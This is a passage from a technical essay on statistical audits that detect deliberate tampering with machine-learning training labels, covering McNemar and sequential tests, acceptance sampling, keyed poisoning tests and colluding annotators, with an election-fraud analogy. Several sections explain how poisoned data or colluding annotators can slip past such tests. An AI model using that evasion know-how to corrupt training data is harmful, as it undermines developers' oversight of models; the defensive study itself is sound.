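McNemar's test does not require a known rate because it uses the direction of the disagreements. If auditors and original annotators make the same kinds of mistake, the auditors should change about as many labels from negative to positive as from positive to negative. Someone who flips labels in one direction upsets this balance.

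In the example, honest disagreement affects 5% of all items in each direction. The attacker moves 2% of all items from positive to negative. The auditors label nine-tenths of those positive, which adds 1.8% to one type of disagreement. They would have disagreed with the other tenth anyway, but now the flipped label matches theirs, which takes 0.2% off the other type. For 1,790 audited items, the expected counts are:

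| | Audit label positive | Audit label negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded label positive** | 773 | 86 |
| **Recorded label negative** | 122 | 809 |

McNemar's test ignores the 1,582 agreements. If b and c are the two counts of disagreements, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Here it is (122 − 86) / √208 = 2.5, for a one-sided p-value of 0.6%.

To plan the sample, let ψ be the expected share of items with any disagreement (11.6%) and δ the expected difference between the two types (6.8% − 4.8% = 2%). One common formula, which *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* uses to plan a comparison of two questionnaires for cancer patients, is

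n = (1.645 × √ψ + 0.842 × √(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

This gives about 1,790 audit labels. A slightly different approximation gives 1,775. Düvel and Kopiez (2022) present this second approximation in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, a guide to planning listening experiments, and advise researchers to use the larger of such estimates.

The choice of test version matters more in small samples. The exact version calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each disagreement were a coin toss. Düvel and Kopiez recommend it, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious. They compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, and the exact test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, against a target of 5%. This caution also makes the test miss more real differences.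 They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split from the one-sided p-value, and whose false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. In a study of 161 cancer patients, 16 changed in one direction and 6 in the other, which gave a two-sided p-value of 5.3% with the exact version and 3.5% with the mid-p version. Their comparison supports using the mid-p version when an audit finds only a few dozen disagreements.

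McNemar's test needs no outside estimate of honest disagreement, but it assumes that honest disagreement is symmetric. That assumption can fail badly when one class is rare. Suppose that 10% of items are positive, the recorded labels are all correct, and the auditors get 10% of each class wrong. They will then change 1% of all items from positive to negative and 9% from negative to positive. With 1,790 labels, that is about 18 disagreements in the first direction and 161 in the second, so the test will almost certainly raise a false alarm. Symmetry is most plausible when auditors and annotators have equal skill and the developer combines each group's labels in the same way.

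McNemar's test also can't detect equal numbers of flips in both directions, whereas the overall disagreement rate rises to 11.6% whichever way the labels were flipped. An auditor can run both tests on one sample, and using a 2.5% significance level for each keeps the total false-alarm rate to about 5%. At that level, McNemar's test needs about 2,275 labels for 80% power, and the test of the overall rate needs about 2,870.

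The table shows how the sample size changes with the amount of tampering.

| Test | 1% of labels flipped | 2% flipped | 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share in a fresh sample | 15,500 | 3,860 | 615 |
| Relabelling, perfect auditor | 161 | 80 | 32 |
| Relabelling, known 10% honest disagreement | 8,900 | 2,275 | 386 |
| McNemar's test, 10% honest disagreement | 6,680 | 1,790 | 345 |

Halving the number of flips doubles the sample size a perfect auditor needs but roughly quadruples the other sample sizes. Ballot comparison and ballot polling differ in the same way.

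### More than two classes

With more than two classes, an auditor can extend McNemar's test in two ways. Bowker's test compares the two directions of disagreement for every pair of classes. If nᵢⱼ is the number of items with recorded label i and audit label j, the test adds up

(nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ)² / (nᵢⱼ + nⱼᵢ)

over all pairs and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared chance deviations. The Stuart–Maxwell test asks only whether each class has the same total among the recorded labels as among the audit labels.

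Bowker's test can detect a circular attack that the Stuart–Maxwell test misses. Suppose someone changes some labels from "toxic" to "harmless", the same number from "harmless" to "unclear" and the same number from "unclear" to "toxic". Every class keeps its total, so the Stuart–Maxwell test doesn't detect the change. If each of the three pairs of classes has 60 disagreements in one direction and 40 in the other, Bowker's statistic is 3 × 20²/100 = 12, which gives a p-value of 0.7%.

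Bowker's test loses power as the number of classes grows. Twenty classes make 190 pairs, and chance differences in 189 of them can hide tampering in the other. If McNemar's test would detect an imbalance 80% of the time in a two-class set, Bowker's test would detect the same imbalance among 20 classes only about 9% of the time. If the developer has reason to worry about one pair of classes, such as "toxic" and "harmless", it is better to name that pair in the published plan and test it separately.

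### Testing many annotators at once

Testing each annotator separately makes it easier to detect tampering by a few of them. Suppose 100 annotators each supplied 500 of the 50,000 labels, and four of them marked all their positive items as negative. This flips 1,000 labels, as before, but auditors will disagree with half of the labels from those four and with 10% of everyone else's.

Auditors relabel 20 items from each annotator, or 2,000 in all. A test at the 5% level flags anyone with five or more disagreements. It will almost certainly catch the four tamperers, but it will also flag about four of the 96 honest annotators, so about half of the accusations will be false.

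The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. The test then flags an annotator only if the p-value is 0.05% or lower, which takes at least eight disagreements. The chance of accusing at least one honest annotator falls to about 4%, but the test misses each tamperer 13% of the time.

False-discovery control allows some false accusations but limits their expected share of all accusations. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the kth a limit of k × q/m, where m is the number of annotators and q is the acceptable false share. The auditor finds the largest k whose p-value is no greater than its limit, and flags the annotators with the k smallest p-values. Suppose the four tamperers had 7, 9, 10 and 12 disagreements, and nobody else had more than 6. With q = 10%, the fourth-smallest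 p-value is 0.24%, below its limit of 0.4%, so the procedure flags all four. The fifth is 1.1%, above its limit of 0.5%. The Bonferroni correction would have missed the tamperer with seven disagreements.

In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) looked for annotators who favour the left or right option when comparing two items, while limiting the share of flagged annotators who are actually unbiased. For each annotator, their method adds a "knockoff" to the statistical model, an artificial variable that resembles the real one but has no true effect. The method uses the number of knockoffs that appear biased to estimate how many annotators it has wrongly flagged. They simulated 150 annotators, 50 of them biased, and set a target of 10% for the share wrongly flagged. The actual share was between 9.7% and 12.6%, and the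 method found at least 48 of the 50 biased annotators on average.

In real data on judging people's ages from photographs, the method flagged 17 of 94 annotators. One had chosen the left image 63 times out of 63, but others were less obvious. In another data set, two annotators had each chosen the left option six times out of six, and the method flagged only the one whose choices often contradicted the overall ranking.

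These findings are about carelessness, not tampering. In an image-quality data set, the annotators who always chose left were accepting the website's default answer. The method also compares each person's labels with a ranking calculated from everyone's labels, so it could give wrong results if many annotators worked together. An audit sample provides an independent standard but costs more.

Testing each annotator separately also misses tampering spread across many annotators. If each of the 100 annotators flipped 10 labels, no one's disagreement rate would stand out in a sample of 20 labels. The developer should test the whole sample as well as each annotator, and divide the allowed false-alarm rate between the two kinds of test.

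### Stopping early

Auditors who find 40 disagreements in the first 100 labels may not want to pay for the other 2,175. But they can't repeat an ordinary test as labels arrive and stop when the p-value falls below 5%, because every look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced looks, a two-sided 5% test gives a false alarm about 14% of the time.

Sequential tests solve this problem. The simplest, the sequential probability ratio test, compares how likely the results are under two hypotheses, which in the running example are a disagreement rate of 10% without tampering and 11.6% with it. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 11.6/10 = 1.16 after each disagreement, and multiplies it by 88.4/90 = 0.982 after each agreement. If nobody tampered, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the audit continues, so the auditor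 can raise the alarm as soon as the score reaches 20. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* describes the same rule for ballots, with a threshold of 1 divided by the risk limit.

An auditor who also wants to stop when the data look clean can add a lower threshold. By a standard approximation, an upper threshold of 16 and a lower one of 0.21 give a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The audit needs about 1,400 labels on average if someone flipped 2% of the training labels, and about 1,030 if nobody did, compared with 2,275 for the fixed sample. Some audits will take much longer than average, especially if the true rate lies between 10% and 11.6%.

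The test also works with an unknown amount of tampering. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, describe a family of sequential election audits that one can think of as betting against the null hypothesis. The auditor's money after t items is

M = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − C₁)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − C₂)) × … × (1 + λₜ(Xₜ − Cₜ)).

For a label audit, Xᵢ is 1 if the auditor disagrees with item i and 0 otherwise. Cᵢ is the disagreement rate that the null hypothesis implies among the items not yet drawn. It starts at 10%. The bet λᵢ can depend on earlier results but not on item i. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. Keeping λ at 0.178 and C at 10% gives the multipliers 1.16 and 0.982 again. An auditor who finds far more disagreements than expected can raise the bet and finish sooner.

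Waudby-Smith and colleagues also turn these bets into a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that the auditor updates after every item. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true value, so the auditor can stop at any time or keep going for a more precise estimate.

*Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) uses a separate betting test for each parliamentary seat and updates a seat's test only when officials draw one of its ballots. A developer could likewise run a separate test for each vendor and audit more items from whichever vendor still looks suspicious.

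### Reversing the burden of proof

The null hypothesis in the label tests so far is that nobody tampered, whereas in a risk-limiting election audit it is that the announced outcome is wrong. About fifteen US states now require or authorise such audits, according to Ek, Blom and colleagues (2025), *Doing More With Less*.

Ek and colleagues study a form of ballot comparison that closely resembles relabelling, because officials note only whether each sampled ballot matches its record. The officials then test whether the whole election could contain enough mismatches to have changed the winner. The table shows the average sample size in 1,000 simulated audits of 50,000 ballots, where at least 2% of the records would have to be wrong for the announced winner to have lost.

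| Records that really are wrong | Average number of ballots checked |
|---|---|
| None | 153 |
| 0.1% | 194 |
| 0.3% | 296 |
| 1% | 1,570 |

The first figure is close to the 149 labels that a perfect auditor needs in the running example. But the required sample grows quickly as errors become more common, and once the error rate reaches the 2% limit, officials usually have to count every ballot. With 10% honest disagreement, a label audit under this rule would nearly always mean relabelling the entire set.

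A developer could instead set the limit at 11.6%, the disagreement rate expected with 2% tampering, and try to show that the true rate is lower. If nobody tampered, about 2,370 audit labels would give an 80% chance of showing this. This test needs only slightly more labelling than the ordinary one, and an inconclusive result no longer counts in the developer's favour. The developer still needs an accurate figure for honest disagreement, because one who overestimated it could clear a set that someone had altered.

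### Acceptance sampling for annotation

Factories have long used a similar method, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a delivery. An inspector checks n items from a batch and rejects the batch if more than c are wrong. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied this to labels in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, and believe they were the first to do so. The developer chooses n and c by setting an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and limits on the chances of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one. If the acceptable rate is 10%, the unacceptable rate is 11.6%, and the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting a batch are limited to 5% and 20%, then n = 2,275 and c = 251, which is almost the same test as before.

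The practical difference is that the developer tests each batch while annotators are still working, and can send a batch back. Klie and colleagues note that annotation projects usually don't justify their sample sizes, which are often small. If 5% of labels are wrong, a sample of 100 from a batch of 1,000 estimates the rate only to within about 4 percentage points.

Klie and colleagues simulated the method on two data sets with known errors. Their stricter plan treats an error rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. In CoNLL-2003, where annotators had marked names in text, 6.4% of the sentences contained errors, and the plan rejected almost every sample. A fixed sample took 585 checks, while a sequential version averaged 92. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, the error rate was 2.0%, between the two limits. There the sequential version averaged 462 checks,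 against 682 for the fixed sample, and the results were inconclusive. Klie and colleagues stop the sequential version at the size of the fixed sample so that it doesn't run indefinitely in such cases.

Acceptance sampling is a quality check that measures only the error rate, which an attacker can exploit. A plan that accepts batches with 1% errors accepts them even if half of those errors are deliberate, and even if all the errors concern the same topic.

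### Recent audits that combine people and models

Work published in 2026 extends these methods to labels that language models produce. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* comes closest to a sequential label audit. It tests a system that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. People had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which made 2,268 comparisons. The model's labels matched theirs 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst category. The auditing program concentrated on the categories where it found more errors, so it needed fewer labels to show that something was wrong. This would also help detect tampering confined to one topic.

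Two other papers describe methods that need fewer human labels but keep the random sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) has several language models judge every item, then decides at random, within a fixed budget, which items a person should also judge. The human labels correct the estimate for any bias in the models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's answers by the confidence the model reports and draws a random sample from each group. The result is valid even if the confidence scores are wrong, because they only define the groups.

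*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also distinguishes what the checked labels establish alone from what random sampling adds. In the running example, suppose auditors disagree with 264 of the 2,275 labels they check. If nobody knows how they chose those items, the disagreement rate in the full set could be from 0.5% to 96%, depending on the 47,725 labels they did not check. If they chose at random, a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 10.3% to 12.9%.

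### Keyed tests against an attacker who knows the method

The published method closest to an exit-poll test for training data may be the one in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020). The paper assumes that a developer already has a trusted subset of the data and wants to know whether a new delivery comes from the same distribution. If the delivery fails a statistical test for this, the developer discards it. The trusted subset acts as the exit poll and the new data as the official count.

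Their example uses the Mann–Whitney test, a common way to compare two sets of numbers. The test merges the sets, ranks all the values from lowest to highest, and adds up the ranks R of the n₁ new values. It then calculates

U = R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2,

which counts the pairs in which a new value is higher than a trusted one. If both sets come from the same distribution, U should be about half of all the pairs. The test works well when one set tends to have higher values than the other.

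An attacker who knows how the test works can fool it. Cheng and colleagues drew a million trusted values from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and a million poisoned values that were all either −15 or 15. The two sets are very different, but the p-value was 0.99. The values of 15 are above essentially every trusted value and the values of −15 are below them, so the poisoned value is higher in about half of the pairs, as it would be with honest data. Equal numbers of label flips in both directions cancel out in the same way, leaving the overall share of positive labels unchanged.

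The proposed defence is to transform both sets with a secret random function before comparing them. If the function happens to be x², both −15 and 15 become 225, far above almost all of the transformed trusted values, and the test detects the difference at once. If it is x³, the poisoned values stay at opposite extremes and the attack still works. Cheng and colleagues therefore use several random polynomials and combine the p-values by Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value to a z-score and calculates

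Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₗ) / √l,

where l is the number of polynomials. (The formula printed in the paper divides by l instead of √l, which would make the combined evidence look too weak.) The attacker knows the method but not the polynomials, and so cannot design data to pass.

In small experiments, Cheng and colleagues drew trusted data from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and set the poisoned values to q or −q, where q was 3, 2, 1 or 0.5. In each of 1,000 simulations per setting, they compared two sets of 50 values using nine polynomials. The combined p-values stayed close to zero for poisoned data, and honest data did not seem to be much affected. But each data point was a single number from an artificial distribution, and the experiments included no labels, real training data, trained model or attacker who adapted to the defence.

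The combined p-value is also hard to interpret because Stouffer's method, as the paper acknowledges, requires independent tests, and all nine polynomials transform the same data. In the extreme case where eight of the tests add no information and all nine give a p-value of 16%, the method would combine them into 0.13%. The false-alarm rate could therefore be much higher than it appears. Cheng and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can test the model between deliveries might work out which poisoned data got through.

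Applying the secret function to binary labels would achieve nothing, because any function of two values gives at most two values. A developer could instead use the function to divide the items into groups. Suppose someone flips 500 positive labels on one topic and 500 negative labels on another. The overall share of positive labels stays at 50%, but if the secret rule happens to put the first topic in one half of the set and the second in the other, the share falls to 48% in one half and rises to 52% in the other. Nobody appears to have tested this idea on labels. Even if the rule separated the topics perfectly, auditors would need about 3,860 fresh labels from one half alone to detect the change, whereas relabelling existing items would detect the same tampering with about 2,275 labels and no secret rule.

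## Telling tampering from honest disagreement

If auditors disagree with 264 of 2,275 recorded labels when the developer expected about 228, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone may have flipped 2% of the labels, or the vendor may have changed the layout of its annotation screen. The test gives the same result either way, so to tell these causes apart, the developer has to know how often honest people disagree, and about which items.

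### Why honest labels differ

An annotator, like a survey respondent, has to understand the question, recall relevant information, form an answer and fit it to the options offered. Eckman and colleagues point out that people can make mistakes at every step. Many also take shortcuts, such as choosing the first acceptable option. They often skip instructions and definitions, especially when they think they already know what a term means.

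The design of the labelling screen affects the labels. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a screen for labelling tweets. The share labelled offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share labelled as hate speech from 27% to 34%. If the auditors in a fresh-sample design used a different version from the original annotators, 1,000 labels could show a gap of 7 points, or more than four standard errors, without any tampering. In another study of tweets, annotators flagged fewer as they went on, so auditors who label a few hundred items may look stricter than annotators who labelled thousands.

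Different groups of people also give different labels. Eckman and colleagues cite findings that conservative annotators flag anti-Black language less often, and that annotators in the US are more likely than those in India to see a bird in an ambiguous image. Moving the work from one country to another can therefore change the labels without any tampering. Improving the instructions halfway through a project can too, because the early batches will follow different rules from the ones the auditors receive.

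Most honest errors seem to come from the items rather than the annotators. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labelling error into error from the item's difficulty, from the annotator's lasting habits, and from passing conditions such as tiredness. In 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, the variance between items was about six times the variance between annotators.

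Their model implies an error rate of about 6% on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones. They describe ambiguous items as roughly nine times more likely to be mislabelled, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of error rates. The true gap may be smaller, because they used the annotations themselves to identify the ambiguous items.

An "error" in that comparison is any departure from the consensus, so it may be a carefully considered minority view. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. By the model's estimates, a typical annotator departed from the consensus about 18% of the time but rejected only about 7% of their own labels, though the 7% figure varied widely between annotators.

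Other annotators have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. So an honest decision about data cleaning can change far more labels than the 2% flipped in the running example. Even consistent annotators can disagree, because one may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive".

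### Measured error rates

Published error rates range from about 1% to nearly half. Most recent audits cover benchmarks, the question sets that developers use to test models. Benchmark answers can be wrong in many of the same ways as training labels. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six physics benchmarks. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. *Jais 3* (2026) cites audits of Arabic benchmarks and of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) covers preference data. The table also includes two older sets that Klie and colleagues used.

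| Data set | Estimated share wrong | Method or source |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2.0% | Errors already known, used by Klie and colleagues |
| CoNLL-2003 (names in text) | 6.4% of sentences | Errors already known, used by Klie and colleagues |
| MMLU | 6.5% | A 2025 estimate cited in *Jais 3* |
| 14 Arabic benchmarks | Up to 3.1% in each | Models screened the items, then native speakers reviewed them |
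| UGPhysics | At least 18% | Physicists checked questions that one model always got wrong |
| CMT-Benchmark (physics) | 60% | Physicists repaired 29 of 50 questions and dropped one |
| MedCalc test set | At least 27% | Automated agents recalculated the answers |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (preferences) | 1.4% | Statistical estimate |
| HelpSteer (preferences) | 3.6% | Statistical estimate |
| HH-RLHF (preferences) | 39% | Statistical estimate |
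| SHP (preferences) | 48% | Statistical estimate |

The last two figures are hard to take literally, because choosing between two responses at random would be wrong only 50% of the time. More likely, many of the flagged pairs have no clearly better response. The MedCalc figure has better support, because an audit whose reviewers could see the existing labels put the error rate at 26.6%, and recalculating the answers without seeing those labels gave 27.3%.

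Some disagreements are only differences in form. Ansari and colleagues describe a physics problem where a model answered P/(3√6) and the answer key gave √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model no marks. The physicists examined 152 apparent model errors on three of the benchmarks and found that 148 came from faults in the question, the answer key or the grading. If a label audit compares text or numbers, the auditors need a rule for equivalent answers before they start.

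In many recent audits, reviewers look only where they expect to find errors. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a benchmark by reviewing questions where one system's confident answer disagreed with the key, and acknowledges that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured". Targeted review is efficient for repairing a benchmark, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how much disagreement to expect in a random sample.

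In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), an expert checked 200 random labels from the original data and counted only those that were certainly wrong, because the number of doubtful cases depends heavily on who is judging. This method is closer to what a label audit needs. It also lowers the level of honest disagreement, which makes tampering easier to see.

### An untouched batch as a baseline

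Since published rates vary so much, a developer should measure honest disagreement on its own data. The simplest way is to have the same auditors relabel part of a batch that nobody could have altered, such as one that trusted staff labelled and stored. If the auditors disagree with 10% of the labels they check in that batch and 11.6% in the suspect one, the difference might be due to tampering.

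Because the baseline is itself an estimate, detecting 2% tampering with the same power takes about 9,300 audit labels (4,650 from each batch) instead of 2,275.

The comparison also assumes the two batches are equally difficult. Suppose disagreement follows the error rates implied by Chew and colleagues' model, 6% on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones. If 10% of the untouched batch is ambiguous and 20% of the suspect batch is, the expected disagreement rises from about 9% to about 12% without any tampering. This rise is larger than the effect of flipping 2% of the labels. The developer can reduce the problem by having someone sort the items into clear and ambiguous before the audit, without seeing any labels, and then comparing the batches within each group.

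### Two auditors instead of one

If there is no untouched batch, two auditors can label the same items independently. How often they disagree shows how much disagreement to expect between honest people. Suppose there are two classes, and each auditor and the original annotators independently mislabel 5% of items. Any two of the three sets of labels then disagree on 9.5% of items. If someone flips 2% of the recorded labels, the error rate of those labels rises to 6.8%, and each auditor disagrees with them on 11.1% of items.

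The three disagreement rates are enough to calculate the error rate r of the recorded labels:

(1 − 2r)² = (1 − 2d₁)(1 − 2d₂) / (1 − 2d₃),

where d₁ and d₂ are the rates at which the two auditors disagree with the recorded labels, and d₃ is the rate at which they disagree with each other. With the figures above, the formula gives 6.8%. It assumes that everyone is equally accurate on both classes and that their errors are independent.

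If the auditors' errors are correlated, the method can produce a false alarm. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 for models of the same family. At that level, the two auditors disagree on only 6.1% of items. If nobody has tampered with the recorded labels and their error rate is still 5%, the formula gives 6.8%, the same result as when someone had flipped 2% of the labels.

Even a correct estimate doesn't identify the cause. Recorded labels may have more errors than the auditors' labels because the annotators were less experienced or worked faster.

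### Where the disagreements fall

Someone who tampers for a purpose will often change labels in one direction, on one topic or during one period. McNemar's test can detect the direction, and the auditor can also compare disagreement rates across annotators, dates and topics. But a revised guideline can also cause a jump in disagreement on a particular date, and annotators with similar opinions can lean the same way on a topic. The developer therefore needs a dated record of every change to the instructions, the screen and the workforce. Eckman and colleagues also recommend keeping data on how people worked, such as the time spent on each screen, which suggests careless clicking when it is very short.

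Honest confusion mostly affects ambiguous items, so extra disagreement on clear ones points to carelessness or tampering. Tampering is also easier to detect on clear items. If someone flips a random 2% of labels, disagreement on clear items rises from 6% to about 7.8%, an increase of nearly a third, but on ambiguous items it rises only from 35% to 35.6%.

Searching many groups for patterns produces false alarms, just as testing many annotators does. Dividing a set by 10 topics, 12 months and two vendors gives 240 groups, and about 12 of them will look suspicious at the 5% level by chance. It is better to name the likely patterns in advance, or to test a pattern found in one audit sample on a new sample.

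### Estimating each annotator's errors

When several people label each item, a developer can estimate each person's reliability without knowing the correct labels. The standard method, a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, gives each annotator m a confusion matrix. Each entry hₘ(k, c) is the probability that the annotator chooses label k when the correct label is c. For example, an annotator might correctly label 95% of harmless messages but only 70% of toxic ones.

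If the matrices are known, the most probable label for an item is the class c with the highest value of

log π(c) + Σ log hₘ(gₘ, c),

where π(c) is the share of items in class c, gₘ is the label that annotator m gave, and the sum covers everyone who labelled the item. In practice, the matrices are unknown. The usual procedure starts with the majority label for each item, estimates the matrices from those labels, uses the matrices to improve the labels, and repeats until the results settle.

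If the matrix is accurate, even a lone saboteur's labels can be useful. When there are two possible labels and someone gives the wrong one 90% of the time, the model learns to treat that person's "toxic" label as evidence for "harmless".

The model assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the correct label, and annotators who work together can exploit this. Suppose there are two classes, and three of five annotators agree in advance to give identical labels, which are right on half the items. The two honest annotators are each right 90% of the time, so each agrees with the group on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of items. Random guessing would produce the same rate of agreement, so the model estimates the three colluders' accuracy at 100% and the honest annotators' at 50%. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies collusion as particularly harmful to methods that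 assume independence.

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 60 annotators, some of whom colluded, labelling 5,000 items in three classes. The colluders gave the same wrong label on half the items and the correct label on the rest. As the number of colluders grew, the accuracy of the Dawid and Skene model quickly fell to about 50%. Simple majority voting was less affected.

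One method for separating colluding annotators from honest ones uses the rates at which annotators agree with one another. If honest annotators follow the Dawid and Skene model, their patterns of agreement are all combinations of a few basic patterns, at most nine when there are three classes. Colluders' patterns need not fit, so the method can split the annotators into two groups. To tell which group is honest, it needs either one trusted annotator or the assumption that most annotators are honest. An auditor could serve as the trusted annotator if they label items that the original annotators also labelled.

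The method found nearly all the colluders when they were right on every item they did not corrupt. It failed when 30% of annotators colluded on only a small share of items and imitated ordinary annotators on the rest, because it put everyone in one group. A careful attacker would probably collude this way. The method also can't be used on a training set that keeps only one final label per item.

### Hausmann and Rigobon's two-measure test

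Hausmann and Rigobon tried to separate fraud from error in Venezuela's 2004 referendum by using two imperfect measures of how people meant to vote: the number of people at each voting centre who had signed the petition for the referendum, and the exit poll. Some signers later changed their minds or stayed at home, while the poll depended on who agreed to answer. Hausmann and Rigobon argued that the errors in the two measures should be unrelated because they have different causes. If both measures predict more Yes votes than the official count at the same centres, the count may be wrong there.

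For each centre, let x be the number of people who meant to vote Yes and f the change that fraud made to the count. The official Yes votes v, the exit poll e and the signatures s are then

v = x + f,
e = αx + ε,
s = βx + η,

where α and β allow each measure to be too high or too low everywhere, and ε and η are its errors at a particular centre. Dividing the poll figure by α gives a prediction of the Yes vote, and the official count differs from it by f − ε/α. The count differs from the prediction based on signatures by f − η/β. If f, ε and η are unrelated, the covariance of these two differences, or residuals, is the variance of f. It is zero if there was no fraud.

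The difficulty is that α and β are unknown. An ordinary regression of votes on the poll gives a slope of

α var(x) / (α² var(x) + var(ε)),

which is below the correct value of 1/α because the noise in the poll flattens the line. The regression on signatures has the same problem. Part of x then remains in both residuals, which makes them correlated even in an honest election. Hausmann and Rigobon therefore used each measure to correct the other, a technique called instrumental variables. They estimated the poll's slope as cov(s, v)/cov(s, e), which equals 1/α if the errors in the signatures are unrelated to those in the poll and to fraud.

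They applied the method to 342 centres, using logarithms and adjusting for turnout and newly registered voters. The correlation between the residuals was 0.24 under ordinary regression and 0.17 after the correction. The corrected covariance was about three standard errors from zero, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

The test can detect only fraud that varies from centre to centre. If someone had removed 30% of the Yes votes everywhere, the slopes or constants would have changed but the residuals would not have. For the same reason, the test doesn't measure the total amount of fraud.

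In Hausmann and Rigobon's illustration, someone rigged 3,000 of 4,580 centres. If the fraud was equally severe at each of those centres, a rough calculation from the covariance they found, 0.0077, implies that it removed about 17% of the Yes votes there. The true Yes share would then have been about 46% instead of 41%, so Yes would still have lost. Other patterns of fraud would give other totals.

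### The critics and the key assumption

Weisbrot and colleagues objected that the errors in the polls and signatures might well be related. If they are, the covariance can be positive without any fraud. When α and β are both 1, and c is the covariance between the two sets of errors, an honest count gives residuals with a covariance of

c × var(x) / (var(x) + c).

They also suggested how this could happen. Officials had disqualified 375,000 signatures, including those of dead people, children and foreigners. False signatures may have been easiest to add in areas that supported Chávez, where few real voters would sign. Many of his supporters in those areas may also have refused to talk to opposition interviewers. Both measures would then have exaggerated the Yes vote in the same places. Weisbrot and colleagues offered this only as one possibility and had no data on where the false signatures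 came from.

Courage could also have linked the errors. Signing the petition was a public act, and someone willing to oppose the president publicly was probably also more willing to answer an interviewer. Both measures would be too high at centres where the president's opponents were unusually outspoken. Even a weak correlation between the errors, about 0.17, would explain the result without any fraud.

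Paper receipts matched the machines at the audited centres, so if the residuals were still correlated there, changes to the electronic count could not be the reason. But there would be little data, because the auditors checked only 150 polling stations, and only about 11 of the 342 centres with exit polls would be expected to contain one. A better check would apply the same correlation test to polls and signatures from an undisputed election.

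The Carter Center's reply dealt mainly with the disputed audit sample and did not address the two-measure test. It reported a correlation of 0.988 between signatures and Yes votes across 4,582 centres, but these were raw counts, and large centres tend to have more of both. Carriquiry accepted that the data differed from what the model predicts for an honest count, but thought there could be many explanations besides fraud. That seems the fairest reading, because the conclusion of fraud depends on an assumption that nobody has verified.

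### The same test on batches of labels

A developer could apply the two-measure test to a training set that arrives in batches. Suppose there are 100 batches of messages, and the true share of toxic messages varies between them with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The developer predicts each batch's share in two ways, using a classifier trained on old, trusted labels and the share of messages that users reported. Once scaled correctly, the two predictions have errors with standard deviations of 2 and 3 points, respectively. The developer then compares each batch's recorded share of toxic messages with both predictions.

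Now suppose someone relabels toxic messages as harmless in a random quarter of the batches, lowering the recorded toxic share in those batches by 4 points. The variance of this change is 0.25 × 0.75 × 4² = 3. The two residuals have variances of 3 + 2² = 7 and 3 + 3² = 12, so their correlation is 3/√(7 × 12) = 0.33. With 100 batches, the standard error from chance alone is about 0.1, so the test would probably detect the tampering.

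The table compares this with batches that nobody has tampered with.

| Situation | Expected correlation between the residuals |
|---|---|
| No tampering, unrelated errors, ordinary regression | 0.19 |
| No tampering, unrelated errors, corrected slopes | 0 |
| Tampering lowers a quarter of batches by 4 points | 0.33 |
| No tampering, but the predictors' errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.53 |
| No tampering, but new instructions lower a quarter of batches by 4 points | 0.33 |

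The two predictors' errors are likely to be correlated if the developer replaces the user reports with a second classifier trained on the same data. For example, if neither classifier has seen a new slang term that makes harmless messages look toxic, both will predict too many toxic messages in every batch where the term is common. Honest annotators who understand the slang will label fewer messages toxic than predicted, and the test will raise a false alarm. In this example, a correlation of about 0.3 between the predictors' errors would be enough to look like the tampering.

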